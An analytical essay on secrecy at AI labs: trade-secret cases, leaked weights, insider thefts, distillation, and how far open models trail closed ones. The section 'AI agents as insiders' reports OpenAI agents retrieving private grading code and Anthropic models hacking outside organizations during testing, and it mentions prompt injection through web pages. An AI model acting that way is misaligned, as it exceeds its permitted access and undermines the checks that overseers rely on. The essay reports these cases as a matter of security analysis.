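### Waymo and the misdirected email

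Anthony Levandowski was a leading engineer in Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. In December 2015 he downloaded about 14,000 files to his work laptop, including designs for lidar, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser pulses. According to Waymo, he then copied files to an external drive and reformatted the laptop. He resigned in January 2016 and founded a self-driving truck company, Otto, which Uber bought that summer.

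In December 2016, a year after the downloads, a supplier apparently copied a Waymo employee by mistake on an email that showed an Otto circuit board. Waymo thought the board closely resembled its own design and sued Uber in February 2017. Waymo's investigators could reconstruct the downloads from computer records, but nobody had stopped the downloads at the time.

The courts established less than Waymo alleged. In May 2017 the judge found strong evidence that Levandowski had taken the files, and he ordered Uber to keep him away from lidar work. But the companies settled a few days into the trial in February 2018, before the jury decided whether Uber had used any trade secrets. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information. In 2020 Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing one document, a spreadsheet that tracked the project's progress.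 He received an 18-month sentence, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served it.

The settlement is a poor measure of the damage because it reflects what both sides thought a trial might cost them. Nobody showed that the files had brought Uber any closer to a working self-driving car.

### TSMC's research director

Liang Mong-song was a research director at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. He had helped develop several generations of its manufacturing processes, so he could take valuable knowledge to a competitor without copying any files. He left in February 2009 and soon began teaching at a South Korean university with close ties to Samsung, TSMC's main rival. He formally joined Samsung in July 2011, after his non-compete had expired.

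TSMC sued later that year, alleging that Liang had passed on its trade secrets. TSMC's experts compared the two companies' chips and reported that Samsung's had come to resemble TSMC's in several manufacturing features. The resemblance is circumstantial evidence, because engineers who face the same physical limits often arrive at similar designs, and Samsung had a large research program of its own.

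In 2014 a Taiwanese court barred Liang from disclosing TSMC's secrets and from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld the ruling in August 2015, with about four months of the ban left. By then Samsung had begun mass production of its next generation of chips, some months before TSMC. Liang may have contributed a great deal to that lead, but it is hard to tell how much of his contribution came from any secrets he took and how much from his skill as an engineer.

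A rule against copying files would not have helped TSMC much, because the knowledge it feared losing was in Liang's head. Employees can take even detailed recipes without leaving a digital trace. In December 2025, South Korean prosecutors alleged that a former Samsung employee had written out hundreds of steps of a memory-chip process by hand before joining CXMT, a Chinese competitor.

### Apple and OpenAI

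Apple, which is famous for its secrecy, sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former employees in July 2026. The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft of trade secrets* (2026) reported Apple's allegation that one former employee kept a company laptop and used a flaw in its login system to download dozens of confidential hardware files. *Apple sues OpenAI for stealing hardware designs* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Apple also alleges job candidates brought prototypes to "show and tell" interviews.

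OpenAI denies the allegations and argues that Apple is trying to stop people from changing jobs and treating ordinary interviews as theft. On October 14, OpenAI alleged that an unnamed employee had sent more than 100 confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts before returning to Apple after six months at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (Stanciuc, 2026), he sent some of them just after midnight on his last day, June 2. OpenAI also claims that he presented its plans to senior Apple executives. Apple replied that it had found no OpenAI files on its servers and no evidence for the claims.

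No court has decided whether either company stole anything. Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He’s ‘Likely’ to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reported that the judge said at a hearing he was "highly likely" to bar OpenAI from using Apple's information. OpenAI then agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, and the agreement provides for forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. The trial is set to begin on July 19, 2027, about a year after Apple sued, according to *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI’s ongoing legal battle* (Sellers, 2026). The damage to either side is unknown because the products at issue are not yet on sale.

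Unlike most lawsuits, this dispute comes with a rough count of the people who moved. Constantin says more than 400 former Apple employees are at OpenAI. Apple says that at least 11 people besides the two it is suing kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. If every accusation is true, that is about 3% of those who moved.

Suppose that a fifth of an AI lab's staff leave each year, a tenth of those leavers join a direct rival, and 3% of those who join a rival take confidential material. That would produce 600 cases per million employees a year, which is in the upper part of the range for p estimated from the records of spies and leakers. If half of the leavers joined a rival, there would be 3,000 cases per million, well above the range. Most of these cases would not be fatal leaks, because a few hardware files rarely contain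 a whole product. Apple's accusations may also turn out to be wrong. Even so, leaving for a rival seems to carry much more risk than an ordinary year of employment.

### A secret that lasted more than thirty years

Henry Bessemer, the inventor better known for his steel process, made his first fortune in the 1840s from bronze powder, which printers and decorators used as imitation gold. German craftsmen made it slowly by hand and sold it at a high price. Bessemer designed machines that made it far more cheaply, and he did not patent them because a patent would have published the design.

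According to his autobiography, he sent the drawings for different parts to engineering firms in different towns, so that none of them could tell what the whole machine was for. He assembled the machines himself in a locked building in London and had his wife's three brothers run them. The family kept the method secret for more than thirty years.

Bessemer had unusually favorable conditions. The few people who knew the method were relatives who shared in the profits and had little reason to leave. Customers had no need to visit the factory, and the powder they bought revealed almost nothing about the machines. Copying the process would have required building a set of complicated machines, so a chance remark would not have helped a competitor much. The technology also changed slowly enough for an old method to remain profitable for decades.

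A lab that offers its model over the internet has one of these advantages, because customers see only the model's output. It usually lacks the others when protecting its algorithmic insights, because hundreds of ambitious employees may know them and many other labs are trying to discover them.

### Weights compared with insights

The experience of ordinary companies suggests that weights are easier to keep secret than insights, at least from commercial rivals in the same country. A hosted model is like a process inside a closed factory, and research managers considered processes easier to protect than products on sale. An established competitor would also take a serious legal risk by using a stolen model, and many of its employees would have to know about it. In 2006 a Coca-Cola secretary and two accomplices offered PepsiCo confidential documents and a sample of an unreleased drink. PepsiCo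 told Coca-Cola, and the FBI arrested all three.

That comparison has limits. Few factories contain a secret that anyone can copy completely in a few hours and use at once. Google failed to stop Levandowski from downloading about 10 gigabytes of files, which shows that even a sophisticated technology company can miss a large download by a trusted insider. Terabytes of weights should be easier to notice. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to deter a foreign intelligence service or a company that its government protects.

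Algorithmic insights are much closer than weights to what Mansfield measured. Unless a lab keeps secrets considerably better than the firms in his sample, it should expect rivals to understand a typical new method within about a year, through hiring, conversation and their own research. But AI methods may become obsolete faster than the industrial products he studied, so a year of secrecy can still cover most of an insight's useful life.

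Managers in the Yale survey considered being first more effective than secrecy, for both processes and products. Secrecy rules can make it harder to be first. Employees at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, asked about restrictions on communication, complained more often about delays than about worse decisions or lost creativity. A restriction that keeps an insight secret for an extra month but delays an AI lab's next advance by two months leaves the lab worse off against its competitors.

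## Known leaks and thefts at AI companies

AI companies have already lost both model weights and algorithmic insights. The complete weights files that leaked came from a small company or from companies that had given copies to outsiders. The known losses at the leading labs are research discussions, code and technical documents, and American prosecutors have charged engineers at Google and OpenAI.

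### Weights that escaped

In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures. Its image model, including the weights, soon appeared on file-sharing networks.

Meta's LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, leaked without a break-in. Meta announced it in February 2023 and sent the files to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but too many people already had them, and hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. Meta is not known to have sued anyone over the leak.

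In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Testers noticed that its answers resembled those of a model from Mistral, a French lab. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. Mensch jokingly suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, and did not threaten to sue.

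In Mistral's case, and probably in Meta's, the leaker did not work for the lab, so the risk depended on how many outsiders had a copy, not on the size of the lab's staff. Neither company suffered much lasting harm. Meta began giving away the weights of LLaMA's successor in July 2023, and Mistral already had better models.

### The silence about closed models

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a theft of the complete weights of a leading closed model (one that customers can use but not download).

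In 2024, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, recovered the final layers of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 by sending queries and analyzing the numbers that came back. They warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. The final layer is a small part of a model and does not work by itself.

The second case involved Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that the company had offered only to about 40 partners. Imbryk Gazette's *The Sovereign* (2026), a weak source, reported in April that unauthorized users had guessed the model's online location. It quoted Anthropic confirming to Bloomberg that it was investigating a claim that someone had gained access through a vendor's systems. If the claim is right, the intruders could use the model until Anthropic shut them out, but they did not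 get a copy of it.

The lack of a known theft is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND center behind the study of model weights, gave the example of the SolarWinds hack in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Starting in 2019, hackers whom experts link to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in SolarWinds' software updates. About 18,000 organizations installed it, and the hackers chose more than 200 of them to spy on, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. They had access for about 14 months before anyone caught them. Even afterwards, Nevo said, it was hard to establish exactly what they had copied, partly because companies often try to play down their losses.

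A rough calculation also suggests that luck could explain why no insider at a leading lab is publicly known to have stolen its weights. Suppose five leading labs have each had 100 people who could copy the weights for three years, or 1,500 person-years in all. Let p be the chance that a given person steals them in a given year. If p is 100 per million, the middle of the range drawn from records of spies and leakers, there is an 86% chance that none of those people has stolen the weights. At 1,000 per million, the top of the range, that chance falls to 22%. Even at that rate, if only one theft in ten becomes public, there is an 86% chance that the public would have heard of none.

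Nevo is more pessimistic about insiders. He argued that no lab's chief executive has 50 employees who each deserve at least 98% confidence that they would not steal the weights. At 98% each, the chance that none of the 50 would steal them is only 36%. Rodriguez and Harris did not ask him what period he meant. If 2% were a yearly rate, 1,500 person-years would have produced about 30 thefts, and the public would probably know of at least one unless well over 90% had stayed hidden. The lack of any publicly known case is therefore some reason to doubt a rate that high, but it doesn't help distinguish between the much lower rates in the range.

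### The intrusion into OpenAI's discussions

Early in 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and seemed to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

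The public learned of the intrusion 15 months later, when the New York Times reported it in July 2024. OpenAI has not disclosed how much the hacker copied or how long the hacker had access, and no prosecution is publicly known.

Compartments fail when staff share research on an internal forum, just as they do on a shared network. The case also shows why thefts of insights may be missing from the public record. American breach-notification laws mostly cover personal data, so a company that loses only research ideas often doesn't have to disclose the theft, and by disclosing it the company would alert rivals that the stolen material exists.

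### Engineers who copied files

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software for its AI supercomputers. In a 2024 indictment, the Justice Department accused him of moving trade secrets from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese AI companies. The uploads began in May 2022. Before uploading the contents of Google's files, he copied them into a notes application and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. Prosecutors also alleged that while he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make him appear to be at work.

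Google did not notice the engineer's uploads until December 2023, about a year and a half after the first one, when he transferred more files. By then he had founded his own company in China and presented it to investors in Beijing. He had taken more than 2,000 pages, according to SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026). The pages described Google's AI chips and the systems that make thousands of chips work together, but did not include a model's weights.

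On January 29, 2026, a San Francisco jury took three hours to convict a former Google engineer of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, Bloomberg Government reported in *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison and each espionage count up to 15, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026). The Justice Department called the case the first successful prosecution over AI theft by China, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Such convictions may be rare as much because these thefts are hard to discover and prove as because few occur.

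xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, caught a suspected theft much sooner. In August 2025 it sued an engineer who had been among its earliest technical employees. It alleged that he copied confidential files to a personal device in late July, three days before he resigned to join OpenAI, and then renamed files and deleted logs to hide it. xAI says it discovered the copying about two and a half weeks later, during a review of its security records, and that he admitted taking files. It has not made public how many there were.

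In September 2025 a judge temporarily barred the engineer from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI also sued OpenAI, but the judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because it did not plausibly allege misconduct by OpenAI itself. The judge allowed xAI to revise the complaint. The engineer had sold millions of dollars' worth of xAI shares shortly before leaving. Employees have less reason to protect a company's secrets once they can sell their shares in it.

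### The recorder in the conference room

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On October 9, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

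Alfozan had no right to enter the room. According to the FBI's affidavit, as reported in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026), only executives and their assistants could reserve it, and meetings there often covered proprietary research and product plans. About six weeks earlier, the affidavit says, he had asked an AI agent inside OpenAI which rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met outside partners. The FBI believes he hid the recorder around September 28, two days before the staff found it. On October 5, a newly installed camera filmed him checking behind the television, and security staff found a second recording board in a bag he had left in a printer room.

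The recorder may not have captured anything. OpenAI could not recover or decrypt any files on the recorder's memory card and says it lost no weights, source code or customer data, according to *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026).

The alleged link to Saudi Arabia is also in dispute. Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture, but they have not charged him with espionage. They argued that he might flee, citing his family's one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia. His lawyers replied that the family planned to spend his paternity leave there and that he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). In November a judge granted him $1 million bail,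 citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors then asked another judge to revoke his release at a hearing on December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

According to ABC News, prosecutors also say he told his Saudi contact that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. If the accusations are true, the shares kept him at the company but did not make him loyal to it. The case also shows that counting only the people a lab has chosen to tell can miss others who learn its secrets. An engineer with no access to the executives' plans could have used a cheap microphone to hear what several teams were working on.

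### Cathedral and Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through outside vendors' software for sales, human resources and IT, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Cathedral carried out the test under an Anthropic program that rewards outside researchers for finding security flaws.

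| | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents reached | Salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages, some of them about advanced models | A limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, with business contacts and basic account records |
| What they did not reach | Says it kept its access to data to a minimum | Customers' conversations, source code and model weights |
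| Speed | Under 12 hours to find the paths in | Several days of failed direct attacks came first |
| Detection | Notified Anthropic | Had flagged some of the activity before the report, and cut off access the same day |
| Conduct | Followed good research practice | Broke the program's rules by not disclosing all its testing, and overstated the danger to national security |

The two accounts mostly disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Both companies have a reason to slant the story, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic is trying to go public. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) adds that one of Cathedral's founders was reportedly involved in an earlier dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Cathedral's report is still a draft, and nobody has published the technical details outsiders would need to judge it.

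The weights apparently stayed safe, which fits the view that a lab can isolate one large file more easily than everything its employees write. Meeting transcripts and Slack messages are more worrying because they can reveal algorithmic insights. If Cathedral is right about what it could read, its agents reached the same sort of material that the hacker took from OpenAI in 2023. Yildirim also mentions a recent "ethical hack" of OpenAI that exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts. Researchers who use a chatbot for work may leave much of their thinking in its history.

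### Code and documents published by mistake

Labs and their suppliers have also published secrets by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic left unpublished documents in a data store that anyone could open. They included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, which was then unreleased, and plans for a private meeting of chief executives. Anthropic closed the store after the magazine Fortune asked about it, and blamed a configuration error.

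Within a week, Anthropic made a second mistake when it released an update to Claude Code, its programming agent, with a file that let anyone reconstruct about half a million lines of the product's source code. Developers copied the code widely before Anthropic could have it removed. Rivals could study how Anthropic had built the agent and which features it was planning, but the release did not contain the model's weights or training methods.

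In 2025 an xAI employee left a working access key in a public code repository. The security company GitGuardian warned the employee in early March, but the key still worked at the end of April. It gave access to dozens of private models, including some that xAI had adapted for SpaceX and Tesla. Anyone who found the key could have used the models but not downloaded their weights.

Suppliers make similar mistakes. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI, which prepares training data for several labs, had left thousands of pages of project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could read. Some were marked confidential and described work for Google, Meta and xAI. Instructions to the people who write and grade training examples can reveal which skills a lab is trying to improve and how.

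Large amounts of data can also stay exposed for years. In 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers published a link that accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of internal data, including backups of two employees' computers. The security company Wiz discovered the exposure in June 2023. Monitoring that would catch a thief copying terabytes out of a protected system may not cover a copy an employee has stored elsewhere.

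None of these accidents is known to have led to the loss of a major secret. But friendly outsiders or journalists found most of them, and a competitor who found one first would have had no reason to tell anyone.

### AI agents as insiders

Labs now give AI agents access to code, documents and computers so that they can do part of the research. Like an employee, an agent has legitimate access and may go beyond what its operators meant to allow. OpenAI said that in July 2026 several of its agents ran commands on the company's research computers and retrieved private code used to grade agents' work. Crossing a boundary within the company is less serious than passing a secret to a competitor, but dividing secrets into compartments does little to protect them if agents can cross the boundaries.

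Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during testing. In PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security company NyxLab, said companies increasingly need to control what agents are allowed to do and which actions require approval.

Agents can cause a leak in three ways. The model may pursue a goal that leads it to take or send information it should not. An outsider may trick it, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. Or an employee may ask it for things they could not easily find alone. Alfozan's alleged questions about meeting rooms are a mild example of the third. The answers were probably not secret, but asking the agent could be faster and less likely to raise suspicion than asking colleagues.

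Whether agents should count toward N, the number who know a secret, depends on how their failures are related. Employees have different loyalties and debts, but copies of one model have the same weights, so if one copy will leak in a given situation, the others probably will too. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a flaw that would make its agents leak a secret. With a thousand copies at work, the risk from that flaw is still about 2%. A formula that treated them as a thousand independent people, each with a 2% chance of leaking, would put the risk at nearly 100%.

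However, the shared weights make compartments less effective. If the ten groups in the earlier example all used the same agent system, and there were a 1% chance each year that somebody subverted it and gained access to everything its agents could read, the chance of losing the whole secret within three years would rise from one in a million to about 3%.

It therefore makes more sense to count each agent system once, with the combined permissions of its copies, and to add its risk to h, the rate of attacks that do not depend on headcount. The number of copies still matters somewhat, because more agents reading more web pages give an outsider more chances to trick one. But a lab can record everything an agent does and revoke its access completely. Unlike an employee who leaves, an agent that keeps no memory or files from a task does not take the secret to its next job.

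### From incidents to a leak rate

The time before discovery varies enormously between the known cases.

| Incident | Who had access | Time before the company knew | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA weights, 2023 | Approved outside researchers, probably | About a week after release | A public download link |
| Miqu weights, 2024 | A customer's employee | A few days after the upload | A public upload |
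| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | An outside hacker | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Google's chip documents, 2022–2023 | An engineer | About 19 months | Later uploads |
| xAI's files, 2025 (alleged) | An engineer | About 17 days | A review of security records |
| OpenAI's conference room, 2026 (alleged) | An engineer without permission to enter | About 2 days | Staff found the device |
| Anthropic's business systems, 2026 | A security startup | Not disclosed | Monitoring, and the startup's report |

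Meta and Mistral learned that their weights had leaked because the leakers posted them publicly. Known cases therefore provide almost no evidence about thefts in which the thief keeps the weights private.

The public cases give a rate for insiders, but not a reliable one. Anthropic's reported headcounts imply about 5,000 person-years of employment from the start of 2023 to September 2026. If OpenAI had twice as many and xAI about 3,000, the total is 18,000. Two insiders, the xAI engineer and Alfozan, were publicly accused in that time, which is about 110 per million people a year. This is very close to the middle value of 100 per million for p, but mostly by coincidence. With only two cases, the count is reasonably compatible with any true rate from about 13 to 400 per million.

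The count could also be too high, because both accusations may be wrong and neither alleged leak is known to have been fatal. Or it could be too low, because it omits undiscovered thefts and cases that companies handle privately. In April 2024, for example, OpenAI dismissed two researchers for alleged leaking. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said he had only shared a safety planning document with outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. Counting these two cases would double the total, although no court has examined the accusations.

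More incidents have become public in 2025 and 2026 than in earlier years, but this does not show that employees have become less trustworthy. The labs have several times as many employees as in 2023, their secrets are worth more, and journalists, prosecutors and security companies watch the labs much more closely.

The record of known leaks includes no cases of careless talk, because talk leaves no trace. A lab would usually notice such a leak only when a rival started using the same method, and even then it could not easily tell whether the rival had heard about the method or invented it independently.

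## How quickly methods reach rivals without theft

Rivals would eventually learn most of a lab's algorithmic insights even if they never stole a file. They read its publications, study its products, hire its staff and work on the same problems. If they would find a method within six months anyway, perfect security keeps it exclusive to the lab for that long at most.

### The ordinary routes

Publication is the most direct route. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and nearly all leading language models still build on it. American labs now say much less about how they train their models, but Chinese labs that release their weights usually describe their methods too. In February 2024, for example, DeepSeek published GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power and that any lab could then use.

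Products also give information away. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they may have several times fewer weights than the models they came from. A steep price cut can suggest that a lab has found a cheaper way to run its models, though the lab may only have accepted a lower profit.

Seeing a new ability is often enough to make rivals invest in reproducing it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister showed it was possible. Epoch AI's example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, with little public information about how it worked.

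Hiring and conversation also spread methods. In Mansfield's survey, they helped rivals understand most new industrial technology within about a year. Finally, labs that start from the same published research and run similar experiments sometimes make the same discovery, as the Stanford and MIT cryptographers did a few years after GCHQ.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

Reasoning models are the best-documented recent example. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024, and announced that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to work through a long chain of thought before answering. It also published graphs showing that the model's score on a mathematics contest rose steadily with more training and more time to think. Rivals therefore knew on the first day that the approach worked and that more computing power would improve the results.

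OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, the problems it was trained on, the learning algorithm or how its attempts were scored. It showed users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the original text, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

Outsiders had some clues before the release. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point to OpenAI's earlier paper on process rewards, which score each step of a solution and not just the final answer. They also note that OpenAI had hired Noam Brown, known for poker programs that plan ahead. By mid-2024, they write, every major lab was publishing research on giving models more time to think.

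| Date | Event | Time since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| November 20, 2024 | DeepSeek offers a preview of its own reasoning model | 2 months |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, with its weights and a paper on the method | 4 months |
| May 28, 2025 | An updated R1 closes the original gap on Cloutier and colleagues' tests | 8.5 months |
| August 2025 | No open model has yet matched o1 on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks | 11 months |

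DeepSeek's method was simple. The company took a model it had already built and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. Correct answers earned a reward, and the model gradually learned to reason at length because longer reasoning produced more correct answers. An experimental version that was given no worked examples of reasoning improved from about 16% to 71% on a difficult American mathematics contest.

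The paper also reported that DeepSeek had tried process rewards and a technique that searches through many possible solution paths, and that neither had worked well enough. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on one or the other, so rivals may have lost some time on unsuccessful approaches because OpenAI didn't disclose its method. But the essential method was public four months after the product came out.

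Rivals that knew the method did not all use it equally well. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model but did not catch up with o1 on the WeirdML tasks. OpenAI's lead lasted four months if measured by when a rival had the method, or more than eleven if measured by when a rival matched the results.

### What distillation transfers

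In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied deliberately training R1 on them, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained some AI-generated text. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought, which makes it less likely that R1 learned to reason by copying o1, and the experimental version of R1 shows that copying was unnecessary.

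Distillation can nevertheless be very effective, as DeepSeek showed by training several existing smaller models on answers from its own R1 model. The table gives some of the results Epoch AI collected. AIME is the mathematics contest mentioned above, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 62.1% |
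| Distilled, 7 billion weights | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distill R1. It concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can cut the computing power needed for broad abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The savings can be much larger for one narrow skill. But distilled models may do well on popular tests and worse on everything else, and a model usually needs its own reinforcement learning to learn to reason in many different settings.

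Distillation transfers a model's abilities without the method that produced them, whereas stealing an insight transfers the method itself. A lab that trains on Claude's answers still has to work out how to build the next Claude, or wait for Anthropic to release it and copy again. Distillation can therefore keep a lab close behind the leader but does little to help it overtake.

### The fight over distillation in 2026

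Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, and attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek the same month in a memo to a congressional committee on China.

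Distillation is not illegal, as Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out, although Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude for it. The labs have therefore relied mainly on technical defenses. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes two that Anthropic introduced in October. One stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. The other isolates models from one another.

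According to Zhou, as of mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, over distillation. The executive branch had no comprehensive policy on distillation. Its main action that autumn concerned chips. Starting November 19, the Commerce Department required licenses intended to limit Chinese companies' use of large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centers.

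The new defenses against distillation may be working. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the Chinese lab Z.ai had missed its November target for its next flagship, GLM-5.5. An anonymous source blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reported that Moonshot had switched to Google and Meta models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. The switch suggests that Moonshot finds such models' outputs valuable.

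### Did distillation close the gap?

There is strong evidence that Chinese labs distill American models, but much weaker evidence that distillation is the main reason they have stayed close behind. The evidence of distillation comes from Anthropic's account records and from Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output.

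The amounts of data are large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, about 25 times what it takes to distill R1. But DeepSeek, whose models were long the strongest in China, accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted. Z.ai was not among the accused labs, yet in June it released what was probably the best open model at the time. Either it was distilling without Anthropic's knowledge or it did not depend much on Claude.

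The labs' use of computing power also suggests that they do a great deal of research themselves. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more of it on experiments than on final training runs. They would have little reason to do this if they could copy their rivals' methods.

GLM-5.5's delay is suggestive, but the claim about its cause comes from one unnamed person, and a three-trillion-parameter model can run late for many reasons. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 that same month, and says a new design lets that model match others about three times its size. If Chinese labs fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much is due to the safeguards, because the chip rule took effect at almost the same time.

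Distillation has probably shortened the gap by some months, especially for MiniMax and Moonshot. No published evidence separates the effect of distillation from that of the labs' own research well enough to give a more exact figure.

### How far behind rivals are

Several groups measure how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI compares models using an index that combines many tests of ability. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six when Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score.

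CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, evaluates models partly with tests that developers have never seen. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about eight months behind the leading American models. On tests that DeepSeek chose, the model had matched American models that were only two months old. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

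In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability on separate tasks and in simulated attacks on whole networks. Open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Other estimates use different indexes. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched an American model from 3.4 months earlier. An October finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

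| Source | What it compared | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models, general ability | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 and closed models | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
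| Cloutier and colleagues | Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.5; GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | August 2026 | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Nearly all of these results fall between four and eight months. That range also fits the longer record. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

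The true gap is probably toward the upper end of the range, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Moonshot's Kimi K3 may score above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by UK and US government institutes, found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest leading models.

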